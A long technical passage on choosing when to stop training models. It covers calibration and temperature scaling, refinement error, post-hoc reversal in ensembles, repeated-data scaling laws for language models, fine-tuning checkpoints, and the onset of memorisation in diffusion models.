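Guo and colleagues brought miscalibration to wide attention. They found that a small network from the 1990s was reasonably calibrated but that the deep networks of their day were overconfident, and that dividing the logits by a single temperature corrected most of this overconfidence.

| Network and dataset | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
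| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.83% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet-5 (the older, small network), CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Averaging network, Reuters news articles | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The last network was already well calibrated, so there was little to correct. In the experiments, calibration got worse with more depth, more width and less weight decay. The best calibration required stronger weight decay than the best accuracy did.

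These findings do not hold for all later networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Vision transformers, MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolutions nor attention) and BiT (a family of pretrained residual networks) were more accurate and better calibrated than earlier models. Within most families, larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated. With the amount of data fixed, pretraining BiT for longer gave higher accuracy but worse calibration. The amount of pretraining data made no significant difference.

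*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the newer image models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an expected calibration error of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration errors to 1.6 and 2.1 points, respectively.

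Temperature scaling can worsen calibration when new data differ from the data used to fit it. Hekler and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged ImageNet images. At the two most severe levels of damage, temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 points. The damage lowered EVA's accuracy more than its confidence, which had already partly cancelled its underconfidence. If the owner of the photograph network expects blurry night-time pictures, the validation set should include some.

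Overconfidence therefore depends on how a network was trained. It is still common when a network trains on a limited dataset for many passes, as the photograph network does and language models often do in fine-tuning.

### Splitting the loss into two parts

Cross-entropy combines two kinds of failure, and only one of them is easy to repair after training. To separate them, take all the inputs to which the network gives the same list of probabilities $p$, and let $q$ be the actual class frequencies among those inputs. Their average loss is

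$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = \underbrace{\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The first term is zero when the stated probabilities match the frequencies and positive otherwise. The second does not involve $p$ at all. It measures how mixed the classes are among inputs that the network treats alike. Averaging both terms over all inputs gives the calibration error and the refinement error, which add up to the loss. (Calibration error in this sense is part of the loss, so it is a different number from the expected calibration error.)

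Suppose the network gives every photograph in a group a 95% probability of being a cat and a 5% probability of being a dog, but 80% are cats and 20% are dogs. The average loss is 0.64, of which 0.50 is refinement error and 0.14 is calibration error. Changing the probabilities to 80% and 20% would remove the calibration error. To reduce the refinement error, the network would have to learn to tell these cats and dogs apart.

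This split is decades old. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved a result that makes it easier to use. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is any function that turns its probabilities into new ones, then

$$\text{refinement error of } f = \min_g\ \text{loss of } g(f(x)).$$

Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. Because $g$ depends only on the network's output, it must give every input in a group the same prediction. The best such prediction is the group's true frequencies $q$. Replacing $p$ with $q$ removes the calibration term and leaves the refinement term unchanged.

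Temperature scaling also leaves the refinement error unchanged, because inputs with different probabilities before scaling still have different ones afterwards. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) concludes from this that, with two classes, any improvement in expected loss from temperature scaling must come from better calibration.

Refinement contains more information than accuracy. Two classifiers can each be right on 90% of inputs in a two-class problem and still have different refinement errors. If the first has a 10% chance of being wrong on every input, its refinement error is 0.33. If the second is always right on 80% of inputs and right half the time on the other 20%, its refinement error is 0.14. The second is much more useful to someone who can send doubtful inputs to a human checker.

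### Choosing a checkpoint by its corrected loss

Suppose a run has produced two checkpoints with the following invented validation losses.

| Checkpoint | Refinement error | Calibration error | Validation loss | Loss after ideal recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Stopping at the lowest validation loss selects A, but B distinguishes the classes better. Most of B's extra loss comes from overconfidence that recalibration can correct. After recalibration, B's loss is 11% lower than A's.

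*Propagate, Then Sharpen* (2026) compares two methods of improving predictions about items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. On noisy data, the average loss across six datasets was 2.108 for the older method and 3.088 for the new one. After temperature scaling, the losses were 1.752 and 1.692, so the new method now had the lower loss. Temperature scaling can also reverse the ranking of two checkpoints.

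Berta and colleagues propose stopping on refinement and leaving calibration until afterwards. In practice the steps are:

1. At each check, run the network on the validation set and store its scores.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest validation loss.
3. Record the loss at that temperature, and save the checkpoint if this corrected loss is the lowest so far. A patience rule can watch the same number.
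4. At the end of training, restore the best checkpoint and apply its temperature.
5. Measure the corrected network's loss and accuracy on the test set.

Step 2 has to be quick because it happens at every check. Let $\beta = 1/T$. For an example with label $y$, the slope of the loss as $\beta$ changes is

$$\sum_k p_k z_k - z_y,$$

the average score under the network's own probabilities, minus the score of the labelled class. The average of this over the validation set rises steadily with $\beta$, so a computer can find where it crosses zero by repeatedly halving an interval. Berta and colleagues use 30 halvings.

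If the network classifies every validation example correctly, the slope never reaches zero and the best temperature is zero, which would give complete certainty. Mixing in a small amount of the uniform distribution, with a weight of $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ validation examples, prevents this. With 500 photographs and three animals, no probability can fall below about 0.07%.

The loss after temperature scaling is only an estimate of refinement error. A single temperature cannot correct every kind of miscalibration, such as a network that is overconfident about dogs and underconfident about cats. More flexible methods could, but they might also fit noise in the validation set.

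*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) applies the same separation to training. The first stage trains the main network to keep the classes apart in its internal features. The second stage freezes those features and trains only a linear classifier on them, with an added penalty for poor calibration. This requires a new training procedure, whereas the method of Berta and colleagues changes only which checkpoint to keep.

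### Tests on images and tabular data

Berta and colleagues trained two residual networks, ResNet-18 and a wider one, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They held out 10% of the training data for validation, trained for 300 epochs and repeated each combination ten times. The table gives the average test loss after temperature scaling for three ways of choosing the epoch.

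| Network and dataset | Lowest validation loss | Highest validation accuracy | Lowest corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

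Choosing by corrected loss instead of ordinary loss lowered the test loss by 2% to 4% on the two CIFAR datasets and by 1% or less on SVHN. The gains were clearly larger than the variation between runs on CIFAR-100, but not on SVHN.

Accuracy changed less consistently. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 94.6% to 95.1% with ResNet-18 and from 95.9% to 96.3% with the wider network. On CIFAR-100 it hardly changed, so the lower loss there came from more informative probabilities rather than fewer mistakes.

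They also tried stopping on the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the others). The Brier score penalises confident mistakes less than cross-entropy does and needs no temperature. Stopping on it worked about as well as stopping on corrected loss on CIFAR-10, but no better than stopping on ordinary loss on CIFAR-100.

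The second set of tests used 196 tabular datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 examples each. Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They made five random splits of each dataset, tried 30 settings on each split, and used the same validation set to choose the settings, the stopping point and the temperature.

On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by corrected loss lowered the test loss in most cases. Where it raised the test loss, the increase was much smaller than the largest reductions. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor test loss, even after temperature scaling. Results on smaller datasets were very noisy, and the advantage of corrected loss became clear only at about 10,000 examples (1,600 in the validation set).

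A larger validation set makes small differences in loss easier to detect. In the invented example, checkpoint B's corrected loss is 0.03 lower than A's. If the difference between their losses on a single photograph has a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.018 with 500 validation photographs and 0.010 with 1,600. The owner of the photograph network has 500, so they could easily miss a gain of this size or see one that isn't there.

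In the tabular runs, ordinary loss usually gave the earliest stopping point, while corrected loss and accuracy gave later ones. A patience that suits ordinary loss may therefore be too short for corrected loss.

### Confidence and skill in a simple model

The two parts of the loss need not reach their minima at the same time. Berta and colleagues show this in a model with two equally common classes. The inputs in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the two distributions have opposite means and the same spread. A linear classifier computes a score $s$ and gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

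In the positive class, let the score have mean $m$ and standard deviation $c$. In the negative class the mean is $-m$. Two quantities describe the classifier:

- Its *confidence* is $c$. Multiplying all the weights by 2 doubles it.
- Its *skill* is $a = 2m/c$. Multiplying the weights doubles both $m$ and $c$, so the skill stays the same.

The error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard Gaussian below a value. Both this and the refinement error depend only on skill. For calibration, compare how common the two classes are at a given score. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives

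$$\text{true log-odds of the positive class} = \frac{2m}{c^2}\,s = \frac{a}{c}\,s,$$

whereas the classifier states log-odds of $s$. It is therefore calibrated exactly when confidence equals skill, and if it isn't, a temperature of $c/a$ corrects it completely.

For example, a skill of 2.56 gives an error rate of 10%. If the confidence is 5.12, twice the skill, an input with a score of 4 gets a stated probability of 98%, but the true probability is 88%. Dividing the scores by 2 corrects the stated probabilities. Further training might raise the skill to 3.29, halving the error rate to 5%, while raising the confidence even faster. The loss could then go up even though the classifier makes fewer errors.

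Berta and colleagues then analysed logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights, in the limit of many examples and features. They varied the penalty's strength, not the training time, though early stopping has a similar effect in linear models. In one case, with half as many features as examples and a lowest possible error rate of 10%, choosing the penalty by refinement instead of loss lowered the loss by 2%. In other cases it lowered the loss by up to 25%.

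Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. As the penalty weakens, calibration error usually does so first if most features are about equally informative. The image networks tested showed the same order. If a few informative features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error can reach its minimum first. Choosing the stopping point by refinement error would then mean stopping earlier than if ordinary loss were used.

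The exact correction depends on the Gaussian assumption and on balanced classes. With unbalanced classes, the correction must also add a constant to the scores.

### When averaging reverses the ranking

After training, people may apply temperature scaling, combine the predictions of several separately trained networks (an ensemble), or average the parameters of several checkpoints from one run (stochastic weight averaging). Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that these steps can reverse the ranking of checkpoints. Unlike temperature scaling, ensembling and weight averaging can also reverse the ranking by accuracy.

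They trained eight networks on each dataset. For each run, they averaged the checkpoints up to a chosen epoch, then combined the eight results and applied temperature scaling. The table compares choosing that epoch by each network's ordinary validation loss with choosing it by the validation loss of the final combination. CIFAR-10-N is CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, and the satellite images show 62 types of land use.

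| Dataset | Epoch chosen by ordinary loss | Epoch chosen by final loss | Ordinary test loss at those epochs | Final test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-N, clean labels | 90 | 100 | 0.435 and 0.433 | 0.234 and 0.233 |
| CIFAR-10-N, 17% wrong labels | 8 | 31 | 1.009 and 1.189 | 0.916 and 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10-N, 40% wrong labels | 8 | 25 | 1.511 and 1.643 | 1.437 and 1.399 |
| Satellite images | 2 | 50 | 1.583 and 2.831 | 1.494 and 1.305 |

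On the satellite images, the networks' ordinary loss was much worse at epoch 50 than at epoch 2, yet the later epoch gave the better combination. When they chose by error instead of loss, choosing after the combination lowered the final error from 37.95% to 34.93%. With clean labels on CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference. (The validation and test labels were as noisy as the training labels, which is why some of the losses are so high.)

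Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to how networks treat mislabelled examples. Predictions on these examples changed between epochs about twice as often as predictions on correctly labelled ones. Averaging the checkpoints' weights tends to cancel changes that come and go and keep what the checkpoints share. When 40% of the labels were wrong, averaging raised training accuracy on correctly labelled images and lowered it on mislabelled ones. A network can therefore keep learning useful patterns while the damage from wrong labels hides the improvement.

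They found a similar reversal in instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 8,850 conversations for up to six epochs. From epoch 1 to epoch 2, the plain model got worse at predicting the next token while the averaged one improved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the reversal came between epochs 2 and 3. The full combination scored higher on MMLU than the plain model, and its gain was more than 1.5 times as large when they chose the epoch after combining the models rather than before.

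Reversal is less likely when there is little label noise, strong regularisation or so much data that the network rarely trains on the same example twice. Even on noisy data, it does not always occur. On one set of online discussions, choosing after the combination raised the final error from 50.34% to 51.26%.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared two ways of stopping the training of ensembles of four or eight networks on images, molecules, tabular data and text. They either stopped each network based on its own validation loss or stopped all of them when the ensemble's loss no longer improved. Stopping the networks together meant longer training and consistently gave the ensemble lower error and loss, although the individual networks generally became more overconfident. Temperature scaling afterwards added no significant benefit,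 presumably because averaging had already made the predictions less extreme.

With another training recipe, correcting each image network with its own temperature made the ensemble's calibration worse. Anyone who uses a temperature with an ensemble should choose it based on the ensemble's own predictions.

### Which quantity to watch

The best quantity to watch is the performance of the model as it will be used, after any averaging and recalibration.

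| What the model is for | What to watch on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Only the predicted class | Accuracy, with corrected loss to choose between checkpoints that are nearly tied |
| Probabilities, with recalibration afterwards | Loss after temperature scaling |
| Both | Loss after temperature scaling, with a check that accuracy is not clearly lower than at other checkpoints |
| Probabilities, with no chance to recalibrate | Ordinary loss |
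| An ensemble or averaged checkpoints | Accuracy or corrected loss of the combined model |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy does not always give the best test accuracy, because on a small validation set many checkpoints are tied or differ only by chance. In the tabular tests, choosing by corrected loss gave better test accuracy on average than choosing by ordinary loss, and sometimes better than choosing by validation accuracy.

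Expected calibration error is unsuitable as a stopping signal. A network that gives each of three equally common animals a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated, but it has learned nothing.

Correcting the validation loss with a temperature can remove a false sign of overfitting caused by noisy labels. In the previous section's example, 10% of the two-class labels were wrong, and the loss on the noisy labels rose from 0.33 to 0.47 as the network became more confident in its correct predictions. With the best temperature, the loss is 0.33 both before and after that change. But this temperature makes the network 90% confident, which matches the annotators' accuracy rather than the network's. The owner needs some hand-checked labels to fit a temperature that gives accurate probabilities for the true classes.

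### Using one validation set for both jobs

If the owner uses the same 500 photographs to choose the epoch and fit the temperature, the corrected validation loss will be somewhat too low. Fitting the temperature adds very little to this bias. By a standard approximation, fitting $k$ parameters to $n$ examples lowers the average loss on those examples by about $k/2n$ and raises it on new ones by about the same amount, compared with the ideal parameters. For one temperature and 500 photographs, each change is about 0.001. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss out of 100 can easily introduce a larger bias.

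Experiments support using the same validation set for early stopping and for fitting the temperature. Berta and colleagues compared this simple procedure with five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the temperature on four fifths of the validation set and measures the loss on the remaining fifth. The two worked equally well on the 65 larger tabular datasets. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out too few examples made the temperature unstable, while holding out too many took data away from training. A shared validation set of 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best, and even 1% of CIFAR-10 is about 500 images.

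More flexible corrections are riskier. Guo and colleagues fitted a correction for CIFAR-100 with a weight for every pair of classes, about 10,000 parameters, on 5,000 images. It raised the expected calibration error of ResNet-110 from 16.53% to 25.49%. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports a related mistake, which was to choose the correction with the lowest loss on the data used to fit it. In one of the study's two tests, the chosen correction had a higher loss on held-out data than any of the alternatives, including no correction.

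With 500 validation photographs, it is therefore reasonable to use all of them both to choose the stopping point and to fit the calibration correction, as long as the correction is a single temperature. The owner should report the final loss and calibration from the 500 test photographs, which were not used for either choice. If there are enough labels to try several kinds of correction, the owner should use a separate set to choose between them.

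## Stopping rules for language models and image generators

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and the most common kind of image generator learns to remove noise from a picture. Both take their training targets from the data, so no annotator can mislabel them, and any held-out text or picture can serve for validation. But a model that memorises an example can reproduce it, which matters if the example is private or under copyright. For language models, when to stop depends largely on how often training repeats the same text.

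### Pre-training in one pass

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of text, mostly from the web. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), most pre-training assumes a single pass through the data. Every batch is then new to the model, so the loss measured on it before the update is a loss on unseen text. Training and validation loss therefore fall together, apart from the effect of documents that appear more than once.

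Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula that most developers use to plan such runs, known as the Chinchilla scaling law. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the final loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss due to the unpredictability of language. The second term is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. No term grows with $D$, so the formula provides no reason to stop training. The reason to stop is limited compute, since training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens and $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. If compute doubles, making both the model and the text about 1.4 times larger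 works better than training the same model for twice as long.

Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train on far more tokens per parameter, as many as 2,000 according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). The loss keeps falling, but the model may become harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, after the same kind of instruction tuning. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. The paper found that longer pre-training had made the parameters more sensitive to any later change. Someone who plans to fine-tune a heavily trained model should therefore try more than one pre-training checkpoint.

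### Pre-training on repeated data

Good text is running short in many fields, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times, and validation loss can then turn upward. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest of their formulas adds one term to the scaling law. With $U$ different tokens and $R$ passes after the first,

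$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(U(1+R))^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U},$$

where $P$ is a fitted constant. Repeated text still reduces the third term, but each pass adds to the fourth. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance. Setting the slope with respect to $R$ to zero gives the best number of passes:

$$1 + R = \left(\frac{\beta B\, U^{1-\beta}}{P N}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.3, doubling the amount of distinct text allows about 45% more passes, while a model ten times larger should make only about a sixth as many. More elaborate versions of the formula fit better because each additional pass did more damage than the one before.

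Min's measurements are close to that prediction about size. One of the two models in the table is ten times as large as the other, and both were trained on a pool of 1 billion tokens.

| Training recipe | Best epoch, 153 million parameters | Best epoch, 1.5 billion parameters | Validation loss, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 512 sequences | 40 | 8 | 3.124 |
| Batches of 64 sequences | 112 | 20 | 2.977 |
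| Small batches, with text repacked every epoch and stronger regularisation | 240 | 32 | 2.946 |

Smaller batches make the gradients noisier, which probably acts as regularisation. Batches of 16 were worse again, because the extra steps kept lowering the training loss without helping on new text. Repacking means joining the documents into different fixed-length sequences each time, so the model doesn't see the same sequences every epoch. The regularisation in the last row applies to the numbers that represent each token. The best epoch changed by a factor of four to six on the same text, so the number of epochs from someone else's run is a poor guide.

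Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. After they tuned the learning rate and weight decay, models with 150 and 300 million parameters did best at 16 epochs, and models with 600 million and 1.4 billion did best at 8. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay. With the usual amount, the 1.4-billion model did worse than the 600-million one, even at its best epoch. Combining the predictions of several models worked best when each was trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model, a pattern similar to post-hoc reversal.

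Repeating the training data a few times is often harmless. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), validation loss fell throughout training on four repetitions of the data, but models trained mainly on next-token prediction overfitted at 128 repetitions. Devoting a larger share of training to filling in masked tokens prevented this. Such training only delays overfitting, however. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which covers 24,000 runs of models that learn in a similar way, validation loss eventually rose for every model size and amount of text.

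Stopping at the minimum still leaves the model size to be chosen, because the same compute could train a larger model for fewer epochs. For 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, the ordinary scaling law gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, while the corrected law of Lovelace and colleagues gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one.

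For the largest models, training may have to end before the loss starts to rise. Min extrapolated the measurements to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. The estimated best stopping point was about 214 epochs, which would take 6,144 graphics processors more than 22 years. These figures are only illustrative, because the extrapolation goes far beyond anything Min measured.

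### Fine-tuning and the wrong kind of validation loss

Fine-tuning adapts a pre-trained model with a much smaller set of examples, often over several epochs, and both overfitting and poor calibration return. Berta and colleagues cite several studies in which models that were well calibrated after a single pass of pre-training lost that calibration during fine-tuning. Temperature scaling can correct some of the miscalibration, but choosing the epoch at which to stop is harder because validation loss can get worse while the answers get better.

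The best-known case is InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on answers written by people. The model began to overfit after the first epoch, as measured by validation loss, but more epochs improved both human preference ratings and scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers therefore chose the final model by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

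An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has two equally good replies, and the validation set contains only the first.

| | Probability of the first good reply | Probability of the second good reply | Probability of a poor reply | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.20 |
| Epoch 16 | 20% | 75% | 5% | 1.61 |

The chance of a good reply rises from 60% to 95%, but the loss also rises because the model is less likely to use the annotator's exact words. Real replies are long and there are many good ones, so the loss on a single reference answer measures quality only roughly. Overconfidence can also raise the loss, as it does in classifiers.

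Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues found a more extreme case in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned base models on long worked solutions, using 51,200 updates in every run, so more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
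|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Validation loss kept rising while accuracy improved, partly because the model got better at finishing its responses. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses before reaching the length limit, and after 32 epochs it finished about 89%. A model that doesn't finish can't give an answer, but this failure hardly affects a loss averaged over thousands of tokens.

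Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every token of its training examples correctly. This works reasonably well for the two larger models. The smallest model peaked when it predicted 96% of the tokens and had lost about 6 points by the time it reached 100%. The design also changes the number of examples, so having fewer of them may explain part of the decline. Training on solutions with wrong final answers did no clear harm. In a separate test with 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on one of the competitions after training on wrong solutions and 37.3% after training on right ones, perhaps because the wrong ones came from harder problems.

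Fine-tuning past the lowest validation loss does not always help. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets from companies' real tasks. Judged by validation loss, the models began to overfit after about two epochs. Further training did not improve the quality of their answers, and they became worse at following general instructions. Adding more examples lowered the loss but left the best number of epochs at about two. These results may differ from those of Kopiczko and colleagues because the datasets contained only answers that had already passed the company's own evaluation, or because the tasks were quite different from long mathematical solutions.

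### What to monitor during fine-tuning

The safest signal is the quality of complete answers to held-out prompts. Where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics or code, a program can check them. Otherwise, people can compare answers from different checkpoints, or a reward model can score all the answers and people can check a sample. Recording how many answers finish is also useful, as is testing a few general skills that the fine-tuning examples do not cover, because those skills got worse in the company tasks.

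Validation loss can still help in choosing a checkpoint. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for one model, dataset and training recipe, a lower loss usually meant better answers, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. At the weaker end of that range, the checkpoint with the lowest loss could easily be a poor choice, and the relationship did not hold between model families. One could use the loss to narrow a run down to a few checkpoints, including at least one from well after the minimum, and then generate answers from each.

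The best checkpoint can come before the end of the first epoch. *HelpSteer3* (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to give feedback on answers, training it for one epoch of 1,858 steps and saving a checkpoint every 200 steps. The checkpoint at step 1,400 had the best validation result.

Reward models need more caution because they overfit quickly. Annotators often rank several answers to one prompt, and the rankings are split into pairs for training. Four answers make six pairs, so if each pair is treated as a separate example, the model trains on every answer three times in one epoch. This was enough to cause overfitting in the InstructGPT work. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed the problem and improved both validation accuracy and loss. The reward model in *HelpSteer3* was also trained for at most one epoch to avoid overfitting, and its validation loss was lowest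 at step 80 of 94.

### When image generators begin to copy

A diffusion model learns to identify the random noise that the computer has added to its training pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Memorisation here means reproducing training images instead of making new ones.

Unlike a classifier, a diffusion model cannot fit its training data perfectly and still generalise. If $z$ is a noisy picture, the training images are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate of the original picture that minimises the training loss is a weighted average,

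$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-\lVert z - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

(This leaves out a scaling factor that many models use.) Suppose there are two training pictures, each a single pixel, with brightness 0 and 1, and the noisy pixel has brightness 0.4. With a noise level of 1, the estimate is 0.475, a blend of the two. With a noise level of 0.1, it is 0.00005, which is almost exactly the first picture. The last steps of generation have very little noise, so a perfectly trained model always ends on a training image. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) concludes that the theory of benign overfitting does not carry over to these models. A large diffusion model generalises only because training stops well short of the minimum, or because the model is too small to reach it.

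Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long that takes. They trained networks with about 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and generated 10,000 pictures at many points in training. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they match better.

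Quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images. Copying began later, at about 300 steps per training image. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 animal photographs wants to generate new ones, and that these figures apply:

| Training images | Good pictures from step | Copying begins at step | Safe window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100,000 | 90,000 | None |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 steps |
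| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,900,000 steps |

With ten times as many photographs, copying begins ten times later, but the safe window for stopping starts at the same time, so it becomes 14.5 times longer. Doubling the network's width roughly halved the time to both the start of the window and the start of copying. Training therefore has to stop sooner for a wider network, but the network does not need many more images to have a safe window.

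Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportionality with much larger networks. They trained models with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the share of generated pictures that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100%. When they stopped the model trained on 16,384 images at the onset of copying, it had its best FID of the run, 5.4, and none of its pictures was a copy. The training time before copying began also grew in proportion to dataset size when they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion, and in a text model with 165 million parameters.

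### Why the window widens

As with wrong labels in a linear model, the eigenvalue of a direction sets how fast the model learns it. The features that the faces share keep the same eigenvalue however many faces there are, so the time to learn them stays constant. The training signal specific to one photograph comes from only one of the $n$ examples, so its eigenvalue is proportional to $1/n$ and the time to learn it is proportional to $n$.

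Favero and colleagues proved a version of this for kernel methods, in which the time to fit these individual pulls is at least of order $n/\sigma^\nu$, where $\nu$ depends on how smooth the kernel is. The bound shows that copying takes longest to learn at the lowest noise levels. The proof does not cover real networks, which change their features during training, so the evidence for the law in those networks is experimental.

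Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying begins later with larger datasets even when the model sees each image just as often as in smaller ones. They used every training image at every step, so all the images appeared equally often regardless of dataset size.

The figure of 300 steps per image does not transfer to other set-ups. Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum, and the optimiser Adam needs far fewer steps. Results on batch size also conflict. Favero and colleagues found that copying began after about the same number of steps with small batches as with the full dataset, whereas Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size roughly halved that number. It is therefore better to measure the onset of copying with one's own settings, on two or three small subsets where it appears quickly, and extrapolate to the full dataset.

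Stopping early prevents copying, but the model may still be poor if it has too few examples to learn from. Favero and colleagues also trained models on strings from an artificial grammar whose rules take about 4,000 examples to learn. With 256 examples, the model produced valid strings only once it was copying its training data, whereas with 16,384 it learned the grammar first and began to copy much later.

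### Why a low validation loss does not rule out copying

In these experiments, validation loss gave some warning because it began to rise before copies appeared. The network has to overfit for a while before it can reproduce a whole picture. But every image occurred about equally often in the training data, so the model began to memorise many of them at around the same time. Large web collections contain some pictures and passages hundreds of times, and *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that duplicates are a known cause of memorisation.

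The eigenvalue argument implies that a model should begin to copy an image that appears $k$ times about $k$ times sooner than one that appears once. With a million training images and the figure of 300 steps per image, the model would begin to copy ordinary images after 300 million steps, but it could reproduce an image with 1,000 copies in the dataset after 300,000. At that point the model is still improving on nearly everything else, and its validation loss is still falling. The loss is also an average over held-out images, and a model can do well on all of those while reproducing a few training images exactly. Language models behave the same way, which is why models in the memorisation sinks experiments could recall 100 repeated stories almost perfectly and still predict new ones well.

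Quality scores are no better at detecting copies. Marion and Wu found that FID was nearly the same whether they compared generated pictures with the training set or with the test set, even as the model went from generating new pictures to copying training pictures. In some of their runs, FID also improved, got worse and improved again, so a patience rule based on it could stop training too soon.

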